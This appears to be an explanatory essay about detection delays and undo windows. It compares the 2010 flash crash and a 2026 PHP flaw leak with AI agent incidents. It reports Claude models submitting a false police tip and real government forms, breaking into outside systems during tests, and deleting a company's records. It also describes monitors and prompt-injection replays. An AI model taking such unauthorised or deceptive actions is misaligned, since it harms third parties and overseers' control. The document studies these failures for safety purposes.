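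Most of the evidence about the model's reasoning comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how the incident looks. Its September findings are more credible than its July ones because they are less flattering to its product. Anthropic has published the session's transcript for others to check, and has given METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an investigation. By early December METR had published no findings on the PyPI case. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on that risk report. METR's November study of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is also separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

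Both explanations are needed, but in different settings. Isolation is the more dependable protection for a test that should be offline. However, many AI agents have to publish files, install software or write to people for their work, so their operators cannot simply disconnect them. If such an agent wrongly believes that nobody outside will be affected, it can do the same damage without any misconfiguration.

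## The 2010 flash crash and the 2026 PHP flaw

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then mostly recovered within about 20 minutes. In October 2026, a leak about two security flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, started a race between attackers and website owners. In both events, each reaction set off others. The stock exchanges could cancel the worst trades after the market closed, but nobody could take back the news about PHP, so website owners had to install a fix before an attacker reached them.

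### A program that sold faster as trading grew

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Mini prices follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so investors who own shares can sell E-Minis to protect themselves against a fall. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates such contracts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates shares. Their *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) traces the crash to how the company's program carried out the order. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) adds that many people blamed the fund manager Waddell & Reed, although the agencies did not name the seller.

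The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In an earlier sale, the company combined manual trading with programs that also factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May it sold 75,000 in about 20 minutes.

The rule was less safe because heavy trading doesn't always mean that many investors want to keep the contracts. Some of the first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell very quickly and rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts. At 2:41 they started selling what they had bought, and soon they were passing contracts back and forth among themselves. Trading volume rose, so the fund company's program sold faster.

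In a simplified calculation, if each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within the minute, the rule makes it sell another 0.09*k* contracts in the next minute for each contract it sells. Its sales keep growing if 0.09*k* > 1, which happens once *k* reaches 12. This is the same kind of threshold as *R* = 1 for a worm. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

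By then, the orders waiting to buy E-Minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning. Other traders spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap E-Minis and selling the matching shares. In four and a half minutes, E-Minis fell more than 5% and a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell more than 6%.

### Pauses that helped and pauses that hurt

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price soon began to rise. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but nobody can be certain.

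The fund company's program kept selling for about six more minutes. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it must have sold the other 40,000 while prices were recovering. A large sell order was therefore not enough to cause a crash by itself. Prices crashed when other traders were also selling or had stopped buying.

Pauses made things worse in the market for individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp fall so that staff could check whether the prices were real. This was sensible for each firm, but so many paused at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with stub quotes, offers to buy for as little as a penny that firms entered only because they had to quote some price at all times. *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*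 (Schapiro, 2010) describes a share that opened and closed above $40 but traded for a penny in between. Many investors had also left stop-loss orders, instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level, so the falling prices triggered more selling without anyone making a new decision.

The exchange's five-second pause stopped buyers and sellers together and let them all resume at the same time. But when a single firm withdraws, the selling continues with one fewer buyer.

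### Which trades the exchanges cancelled

After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel every share trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. SEC chair Schapiro told Congress that investors had made more than 17 million trades in listed shares between 2:00 and 3:00, so the cancelled trades were about 0.1% of that hour's total.

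Most of the other trades had happened at reasonable prices. In the worst 20 minutes, over 98% of the roughly two billion shares changed hands within 10% of their earlier price. But the remainder could be as many as 40 million shares, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that the exchanges let many more trades at badly depressed prices stand than they cancelled.

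Suppose a share was trading at $40 at 2:40. One investor's stop-loss order sells 1,000 shares at $15.60, 61% lower, and another's sells 1,000 at $16.40, 59% lower. The first investor gets the shares back. The second gets no compensation for losing $23,600 compared with the 2:40 price, only $800 less than the first would have lost.

Cancellation could also harm the buyer. Suppose a trading firm bought the first investor's shares at $15.60 and resold them at $30 a few minutes later. The resale was only 25% below the 2:40 price, so it stands, but the purchase is cancelled. The firm now owes 1,000 shares it doesn't have. If the price is back at $40, the firm must pay $40,000 to replace shares it sold for $30,000. Database designers face a similar problem when they cancel a transaction whose results others have already used.

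Firms told the agencies that they had considered this risk when deciding whether to keep trading. The possibility that trades would be undone may therefore have driven some buyers away when the market most needed them.

The exchanges could cancel trades that evening because they had a record of every trade and their rules already allowed them to cancel "clearly erroneous" ones. They did not need to know the cause. Five days later Schapiro still could not name one, and the joint report took nearly five months. The cascade was hard to explain even with a complete record. According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), the SEC had by May already analyzed data on more than 19 billion shares, with the best prices on each exchange for every millisecond of the day.

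### The dispute over the cause, and later rules

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, rejected the emphasis on one seller. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-Minis traded that day, and less than 9% of the volume while the order was running. It considered the order ordinary protection against a falling market and said that its systems had worked properly.

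The order's 1.3% share of the day's volume is a poor measure of its effect, because most of that volume came from contracts that changed hands repeatedly. Between 2:32 and 2:45, longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought. The fund company's program sold 35,000 in that time, more than the whole difference. The recovery is better evidence for CME Group's argument, because prices rose while the same program kept selling.

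In 2015 US authorities named another contributor, Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London. He had placed large orders to sell E-Minis that he meant to cancel before anyone accepted them, which made the market appear to have more sellers than it did. He pleaded guilty the next year. His orders may have added to the selling pressure on 6 May, but he had used the same method on many other days without causing a crash.

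Before there was agreement on the cause, regulators introduced a five-minute trading pause, starting in June 2010, for any large company's stock that moved 10% within five minutes. They also replaced the improvised 60% line, which the SEC acknowledged the exchanges had chosen in a process that traders could not see. The SEC wanted limits that everyone would know in advance, and the new limit for an event affecting more than 20 stocks was 30%. Under that limit, both investors in the example would get their shares back, but someone who sold at 29% below the earlier price would not.

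Later rules prevent some trades at extreme prices, so exchanges have fewer to cancel afterwards. In late 2010, the SEC banned stub quotes, such as offers to buy a share for a penny. Since 2013, exchanges have also blocked trades outside a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes.

### How a repair helps attackers

The two flaws in PHP, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. PHP's developers warned in the *News Archive* (2026) that every installation serving web pages was at risk.

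Software developers can't just publish a repair for such a flaw and wait for people to install it, because attackers can compare the new code with the old, find the flaw and attack machines that still run the old version. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* warns that attackers routinely do this within hours. Even a filter that blocks an attack can help them, because they can send it different requests and see which ones it stops.

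The earlier inequality, *d* + *r* < *w*, applies here with a small change. A server is safe if its owner hears about the flaw (*d*) and installs the repair (*r*) before an attacker gets in (*w*). News of the flaw shortens *d*, but it can also shorten *w*. Developers therefore share the repair privately with the companies that distribute it, and everyone publishes at an agreed time. This embargo keeps *w* long while the distributors prepare, so *r* is short when the news comes out.

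An embargo can't last forever. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), a Japanese account of the affair, PHP's developers had noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024 but knew of no way to exploit it and couldn't agree on a fix. On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. If two groups could find it at almost the same time, attackers might have found it too.

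### The leak of 20 October

The embargo held for ten weeks, until a self-employed consultant posted the flaws' reference numbers on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. In an apology reported by Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant said that the post was meant to help other administrators prepare, and that a contact had said there was no embargo. The post, which has since disappeared, was not the only leak.

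*PHP2Shell* is an analysis by Fastly, a company that filters web traffic. It combines Fastly's logs with an account from the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports PHP's development. All times are UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The reference numbers start to circulate, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces the coming repair and moves it forward a day |
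| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working |
| 21 October, 03:59 | First scan by a tool named after PHP2Shell |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software distributor, releases programs containing the repair |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the repair to everyone |

Deleting Calif's video did not remove the copies already on social media. Chainguard's release gave attackers repaired code to study more than six hours before most owners could install it. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation criticized the company for this. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that he had first talked to several other researchers and released the repair to the public, not only to customers. The first scans came more than three hours before Chainguard's release, so it can't have started them, though it may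 have helped attackers who joined later.

By the time PHP released the repair, tools named after the flaw had been used from more than 100 internet addresses. Fastly had stored about 250,000 requests from such tools by midday on 22 October. About a third of these requests were labelled as defensive, such as checks on whether a server still needed the repair, so the total overstates the number of attacks.

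The news also reached people who needed to act. Australia's cyber agency and its EU counterpart issued warnings before the fix was available, and Japan's prime minister posted one on X. An administrator who had to take a shop's website down for an urgent update could now show the owner why.

### Why nobody could cancel the leak

In 2010 the exchanges had a list of the trades they wanted to cancel and authority over the firms that had made them. Nobody had a list of the people who had watched Calif's video, or authority over all of them. The PHP Foundation could speed up its own release, but it could not stop other people from carrying out attacks.

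Owners could still take their own sites offline temporarily. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, CERT-EU, the EU agency that had issued the early warning, advised organizations that could not install the fix immediately to consider disconnecting vulnerable systems from public networks. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* lists London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia among those that went offline.

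Taking a website offline doesn't usually make other websites easier to attack, whereas a trading firm that withdraws from the stock market makes other people's shares harder to sell. One exception was cyber.gov.au. When the Australian government took it down, the site's official advice on the flaw went offline too. Sites that disconnected during the Morris worm had made the same trade-off.

### One repair for millions of sites

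A pause only helps if a repair arrives before the site has to reopen. Hosting companies could install the PHP repair for many customers at once. OVHcloud's *php2shell* describes how the large French host repaired more than six million websites on about 5,000 servers without customers having to do anything. The company offered fifteen versions of PHP, eight of which had no official repair, so its engineers wrote their own.

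Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* explains that an attack built for one server rarely works on the next, because it depends on exactly which software is running and how. Attackers therefore had to do far more tailoring for each server than the Morris worm needed.

Hacktron, a security company, measured how much work this was for AI models. In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, it gave five models a working attack and asked them to adapt it to a different, isolated server. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 3 hours and 28 minutes, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 hours and 10 minutes. The three open-weight models failed. GLM-5.3 made some progress but had not broken into the server after more than 20 hours. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model whose training data Moonshot had stripped of hacking material, did not complete the first step.

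One copy of the faster model would take about two years to adapt the attack to each of OVHcloud's 5,000 servers, but 100 copies could do it in just over a week. It might take less time, because servers run by one company are often similar. The host therefore probably had an advantage of days, which was enough for a company with its own engineers and control of all its servers.

The test covered only one target, so the times are rough, but the result fits Hacktron's suggestion that attackers had trouble because the developers of the most capable models can monitor and ban users. If so, part of the protection is temporary, because an unrepaired server will be just as vulnerable when an open-weight model can adapt the attack.

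Many servers remain unrepaired. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions. On 19 November, Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) cited an estimate by Censys, which scans the internet, that the flaws had exposed over 50 million servers and that more than half still lacked the repair. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* gives much lower estimates of exposure, from two million to just over five million. Censys's figure for the share of unrepaired servers may also be too high, because some distributors repair an old version without changing its number, so it still looks vulnerable from outside.

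### The attacks that succeeded

The first confirmed break-ins were on honeypots, decoy servers that researchers leave exposed to study attackers. Security researcher Adel Karimi recorded attackers running a command on one, and another expert, Marcus Hutchins, confirmed the finding, according to the Czech report *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* on Root.cz. The break-ins showed that outsiders could carry out the attack, but the decoys held nothing of value.

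On 26 October the security company Dream reported that attackers had combined PHP2Shell with another flaw to take over 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. A firewall is supposed to keep intruders out of a network. Its owner may not know that its control page runs on PHP, and so could hear all the news about PHP without realizing that the firewall needed repairing.

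About three weeks after the repair, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Daniel Card, a security consultant, told ITPro he had seen no sign of mass exploitation, though earlier break-ins might still be discovered.

Some did almost immediately. IntelFusions' *Check Point gateway hack ends in wiper attacks on Israel* (2026) describes attacks on Israeli organizations that used Check Point's security gateways, devices that control access to a company's network. The attacks began on 30 October, about a week after a fix for the gateways became available. The attackers entered through gateways whose owners had not installed the fix, left themselves a way back in, and ran a program that destroys data on a server. Installing the fix the next day would have closed the original entrance, but recovering the data would have required a backup that the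 attackers had not reached.

Reports of attacks could also be wrong. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks had linked an intrusion at a European government body to PHP2Shell, but they withdrew that claim on 25 October because they could not confirm how the attackers had got in. The evidence still suggests that the damage was small for a flaw in such widely used software, though it was severe for a few organizations.

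### What a repaired server may have lost

Owners who installed the repair on the first day could not be sure they had done so in time. Amazon's decoy servers had recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the release, and Amazon doesn't know whether such early attempts succeeded anywhere. It advises owners to search their records back to at least that date, according to Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026).

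Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* explains that one form of the attack could read passwords and access keys from a server's memory without installing anything. If a server was exposed while attacks were under way, nobody can prove that attackers read nothing from it. The stock exchanges could look up every trade they might need to cancel, but a website's owner may have no record of what an attacker read.

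The safest response is to treat every password and key on the server as stolen and replace it. This is slow and can break programs that still use the old ones. An intruder may also stay logged in after a password is changed, because many websites keep visitors signed in without asking for the password again. The owner has to end those sessions as well.

Even a new key can leak if the intruder still has access. In a separate attack on Zeabur, a company that runs other people's software, staff replaced a key while the attacker still had access to the company's backups. The next scheduled backup included the new key, and the attacker used that key a few hours later.

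## A false police tip and other agent actions found months later

In July 2026, an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Unlike the owners of PHP servers that October, the police had no warning that they had to look for damage. Anthropic, which had made the model, told them about the false tip 81 days later.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the day of the PyPI upload, one of those pages was a homicide page on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips from the public. The model filled in the tip form and submitted it.

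The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reproduces the message. The model claimed to remember "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect. The model also left the name and contact fields blank, so an officer who took the tip seriously could not have contacted the sender.

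Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A short anonymous message doesn't obviously break any of these rules. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and did not mean to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis may change this view. The message would have been harmless on a practice copy of the page, but because the page was live, it was a false witness statement.

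### 72 days to find it and nine to report it

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that Anthropic told them on 8 October, after finishing its technical checks. Anthropic and the police met on 8 October, which may explain the difference.

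The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of that delay was in detection. Apparently nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip for 72 days, and Anthropic then took another nine days to tell the police. A company can shorten the reporting delay by deciding to write sooner, but it needs a better way of noticing errors to shorten the detection delay.

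Once they knew, the police searched the site's records and found that the tip had gone to spam. Nobody had forwarded it to the unit that vets tips for investigators. Officials did not explain why it went to spam, so it's unclear whether the filter would stop a similar message. The filter also made discovery less likely, because detectives couldn't notice anything odd about a tip they never saw.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes the tip among cases that had "minimal real-world impact". The police replied that their safeguards had limited the effect but did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as someone with knowledge of a homicide. Anthropic is right that the impact was minimal, but that depended on safeguards run by the police, not by Anthropic.

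### If officers had acted on the tip

No investigator received the tip, so any harm to an investigation is hypothetical. If the message had passed the filter, an analyst would probably have set it aside as too vague, and the most likely harm would have been an hour or two of someone's time lost. Under American law, an unsupported anonymous tip rarely justifies even stopping someone on the street.

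The tip could have done more harm if it had seemed to fit something already in the file, such as an earlier witness's mention of a man on the same street. Detectives might have gone back to ask residents whether they remembered him. People sometimes absorb details from questions and later mistake them for their own memories, and striking the tip from the file would not undo that. Detectives might also have told the victim's family about a new lead. If prosecutors later charged someone, they might have had to give the tip to the defense, which could use it to suggest that another person was responsible.

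Anthropic could have corrected the record in October. That would have been compensation, but it would not have undone the weeks the family spent hoping.

### Other forms sent to real agencies

Anthropic's review found more submissions. An unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, and the model submitted the real form instead. In another test, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page where it could still back out.

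Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* reports that Anthropic's agents also sent the State Department 20 unfinished visa applications through its website. The department didn't process any of them. As with the tip, the recipient's ordinary handling of bad submissions limited the damage. This protection may weaken as models improve, since a more capable model would probably have filled in every field.

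### Who noticed, and when

The longest known delay before Anthropic discovered one of its incidents is about seven months. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a security test after it was unable to abort its task, and Anthropic found this in August. Anthropic had disclosed three other incidents in July, the earliest of which happened about three months before, in April.

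The victims' own monitoring didn't shorten these delays much. The first two organizations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Such actions can be hard to spot because an intruder who logs in with a working password can look like an employee, and a false tip looks like any other tip.

In September, the public learned that someone had gained access to an Australian health portal in June. Those three months are only an upper limit on the detection delay, because the people responsible may have known for weeks before the news came out.

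Hugging Face noticed the break-in but did not at first know whose agents were behind it. OpenAI had early warning signs before it traced the intrusion to its own agents. A warning sign doesn't end the detection delay until someone works out that it means harm, and to whom.

### The search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic found its incidents by reading transcripts, the records of what a model read, wrote and did in each run. It began reading them on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. The first search covered 141,006 runs. The three incidents involved six of those runs, about one in 23,500.

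That search was meant to cover every security test in which a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic used an AI agent for it because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests that had been online, including the January intrusion. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR's outside investigation. The search had depended on knowing which tests were online, and the incidents had been caused by a mistake about that.

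In the second search, Anthropic looked in the transcripts themselves for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. The search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. The first stage flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. A person reading one transcript a minute without stopping would need more than 17 years to read the flagged ones and about 900 years to read them all.

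The second search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but four cases are too few to test a search well. A search that catches only half of all serious incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5^4). Anthropic also knew what those four looked like, so they were probably easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of error. An AI reviewer can also be misled by what it reads, as Anthropic's monitor was by the model's reasoning in the PyPI case.

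The model sent the false police tip in July, but Anthropic did not find it until 28 September, after it had published the result of its larger search on 9 September. Either the run was not among the 481 million transcripts searched, or the search missed it, perhaps because one web form looks trivial next to a break-in. An agent that lies in a form leaves much the same technical traces as one doing its job. According to ITmedia, by the time Anthropic found the tip it had extended its review to tests that use live websites and to its employees' own use of Claude.

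A monitor that blocks a harmful action before it happens removes the need for an undo window. Anthropic tested its new blocking monitors on the security incidents and found that they reliably caught the behavior. But Anthropic already knew about those incidents, and a monitor that detects hacking won't necessarily flag a politely worded false tip to the police.

### How delay makes an error permanent

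Suppose a company keeps each nightly backup for 30 days, and an agent deletes a customer's record on 1 March. The backup from 28 February still contains the record, so anyone who notices the deletion before 30 March can restore it. On 30 March the system overwrites that backup, and the deletion becomes permanent without any visible sign, because all the remaining backups were made after it.

In one incident in Anthropic's July report, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. If a company lost records in April and learned of it from Anthropic's notifications on 27 July, it would need backups going back at least 88 days to restore them.

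Logs expire too, and without them the owner may not know what needs repairing. The Philadelphia site still had the tip after 81 days, so the police could confirm that nobody had forwarded it. Many email services delete spam after 30 days. If the tip site had done the same, it would have deleted the false message along with the best evidence that no detective had seen it.

Meanwhile, other people make decisions based on the error. If an agent enters a wrong price in a company's price list, someone can correct it the next morning by changing one number. Two months later, the company may have sent 200 invoices at that price, collected the money and based next year's budget on the income. Restoring the old price list from a backup would also erase two months of legitimate changes. A longer detection delay *d* therefore tends to lengthen the repair time *r* in the earlier inequality, *d* + *r*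 < *w*.

### A 30-day undo window

How many errors someone catches in time depends on how the detection delays are spread out, as well as on their average. A simple assumption is that a hidden error has the same chance of coming to light on any given day, however old it is. The delays then follow an exponential distribution. If *m* is the average delay and the repair itself takes no time, the share of errors caught within the undo window *w* is

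P(*d* < *w*) = 1 − e^(−*w*/*m*).

With a 30-day window and an average delay of 60 days, this is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. The other 61% are discovered too late for restoration.

| Average detection delay | Share caught within 30 days |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 99% |
| 30 days | 63% |
| 60 days | 39% |
| 120 days | 22% |
| 210 days | 13% |

Only the ratio of *w* to *m* matters, so keeping backups for 60 days instead of 30 helps as much as halving the average delay. Longer storage often costs less, but it extends the window only for effects that a backup can reverse, and a tip that a detective has already received is not one of them.

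The delay between finding an error and telling the victim also counts. If the developer waits nine days to tell the victim, as Anthropic did with the police, it has to find the error within 21 days for the victim to act within 30. The share of errors found in time then falls from 39% to about 30%.

The exponential assumption probably overestimates the share of errors found in time when developers search old records only occasionally. Anthropic's July search found errors from both April and July. If a company searches all its records every 120 days and finds every error, and errors occur evenly over time, the average delay is again 60 days. But only errors from the last 30 days before each search are found in time, which is 25% of them. Searching every 30 days would catch them all in time.

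The average delay is also hard to know, because any estimate leaves out the errors that nobody has found yet.

### Early notice and accurate explanations

Anthropic published its first report on 30 July, a week after it began searching. In its hurry it missed the January intrusion and gave an explanation that it later revised. Waiting until its September assessment would have produced a better explanation, but it would have left the affected organizations unaware of the break-ins for six more weeks.

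A warning to the victim needs much less evidence than a public explanation. On 28 September, Anthropic could have told the police which form its model had submitted and when, and asked them to check whether anyone had acted on it. It did not need to know why the model had submitted the form. Only police records could show what had happened to the tip, so an early warning would also have helped Anthropic write an accurate report.

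Early warnings do produce false alarms. Let *p* be the chance that the suspected harm is real, *L* the extra loss from waiting and *c* the effort of checking, measured in the same units as *L*. An immediate warning is worthwhile if *pL* > *c*. Looking up one tip takes minutes, so even a weak suspicion justifies a call to the police. Searching a company's whole network for an intruder can take weeks, so a developer might reasonably spend a day confirming its suspicion first, but it could hardly justify spending nine days.

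Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that on 9 October the Trump administration said it was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. This could shorten the nine days between discovery and notice, but companies would still have to find the errors first.

The case for taking time is stronger for the public explanation, because a mistaken one is hard to take back. Someone who read in July that Claude had simply mistaken the real internet for a simulation may never see the September findings about biased reasoning. A company can reduce this problem by first publishing only what happened and marking its account of the cause as provisional, as Anthropic did in October when it said its view of the police tip might change.

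## Rating agents' tools by whether their effects can be undone

Anthropic's instructions to Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted actions in advance into permitted and forbidden ones, and the false police tip was among the permitted ones. Several research groups have tried to sort actions more systematically, so that an agent needs approval only when a mistake would be hard to undo. The most detailed attempt is Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, published in November 2026.

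The ratings apply to tools, which are single operations that a program offers to an agent, such as reading a file or sending a message. Many toolmakers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software.

### Five classes

| Class | What can happen after a mistake | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent has changed | Act alone |
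| R1, restorable | The agent can bring back the exact earlier state | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Get approval or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Get approval every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

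R1 requires all three conditions for exact restoration. If a tool has several effects, the least reversible one determines its class. The class does not measure how bad the effect is. Sending a customer a birthday greeting is R4, while cancelling a large order might be R2 and cost thousands of dollars.

The greeting gets R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because it discloses something to an outsider. An operator can lower other ratings for a documented reason, but cannot lower the rating of a disclosure. For example, an edit to a private file can count as R1 if the system saves a copy first and confirms that it has done so.

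The rule has a gap because it covers only messages that the agent means to send. Suppose an agent moves a meeting in a shared calendar, and the calendar automatically emails everyone invited. The scheme rates this action by whether the agent can move the meeting back, and the emails don't affect the rating. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

A tool that nobody has rated also gets R4, unless its maker has supplied a description that the operator trusts. This rule is cautious because a rating that is too low can let an agent do permanent damage unsupervised, while an unnecessary request for approval wastes a minute. The same caution applies to the details of each call (one use of a tool). For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can also run a function that changes something, so the first word is not enough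 to justify R0.

### Disagreements over 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, the programs that offer the tools. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools that change anything, more than half are R4 and only 15% are R1. The ratings are drafts, made with help from AI.

To check the registry's ratings, a reviewer rated 148 tools from a sample of 150, leaving out two payment tools for lack of information. The new rating matched the registry's for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and was lower for six.

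The check was not independent, because the reviewer was Sufi and 139 of the 148 ratings began as AI suggestions that Sufi approved in batches. At least one suggestion wrongly put a browser search tool in R0, even though the tool can write its results to a file.

The disagreements are still informative because they cluster in the middle of the scale. The review agreed with the ratings of 28 of the 34 sampled R0 tools and 30 of the 34 R4 tools, but only one of the 31 R1 tools. It moved 15 of the other 30 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking first, so a wrong rating does the most harm there.

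The sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, so the 51% match rate understates agreement across the registry. If each class matched as often in the whole registry as in the sample, the overall rate would be about 74%.

Toolmakers can also describe their own tools. MCP has labels for tools that only read data, tools that can destroy something and tools that deal with outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes and could compare the result with their own ratings for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools. The toolmaker's label gave a higher class for 85 of these and a lower one for 33.

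Many of these differences would not affect what an agent may do. If tools rated R2 or higher need approval, 41 tools would need it only under the toolmakers' labels and 20 only under the registry's ratings. The registry puts ten of those 20 in R4, while their makers call them read-only. Nobody has established which rating is right in each case, so the 118 differences can't be counted as errors.

### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

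Waghmare and Sufi also worked out when their scheme would have stopped an agent to ask for approval. They used 2,158 recorded runs from two public test collections, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in the material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of the 47.

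A simple rule requiring approval whenever an agent writes or sends something would have stopped 18 of those 29 actions. The paper's rule stopped all 29. Once an agent had read any data, the rule treated every tool that could send data out as R4, unless the operator had approved the destination.

All 11 additional cases depend on how the scheme treats web pages. A request for a page goes to an outside computer and can carry information with it, even though fetching a page looks like reading. When the authors counted page visits as ordinary reading, their scheme stopped only 18 actions, the same as the simple rule. The simple rule might therefore have done as well if it had also recognized that page visits can send information out.

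The extra protection added few requests for approval, with 1,904 in the 1,209 runs without an attack, compared with 1,895 under the simple rule. But both numbers are high. The agent had originally completed its task in 770 of those runs, and only 119 of them would have gone through without a request. Users who receive that many requests may start approving them unread. The replay can't show whether they would, because nobody reran the agents or asked a user to decide.

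### What undo commands leave behind

An R1 rating is a claim that an undo will work, and Waghmare and Sufi tested several such claims. Their file experiment compared three ways of removing an agent's edit after a colleague had also edited the file. Restoring the whole saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight trials. A more careful method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, which protected the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in place.

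The third method, a three-way merge, compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version, then removes only the agent's changes. It succeeded in all four trials in which the colleague had edited a different paragraph. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, it left the file as it was for a person to resolve.

Git is the system most programmers use to record versions of their code. The registry rated saving a new version (a commit) as R1 because a command called a soft reset takes the commit back and keeps the files. This worked for ordinary commits, but if the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset kept the files and lost Git's note that a merge was in progress. A programmer who then committed the files again would record them as ordinary changes, with no link to the second line of work.

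The soft reset did worse when a colleague had committed after the agent. It removed the colleague's commit from the branch's history and left the agent's, although the colleague's file was still on disk.

In the database experiment, an agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table undid the agent's action but also destroyed the colleague's row. The database then matched its original state exactly, which hid the loss. A safer undo would first check whether anyone had used the table.

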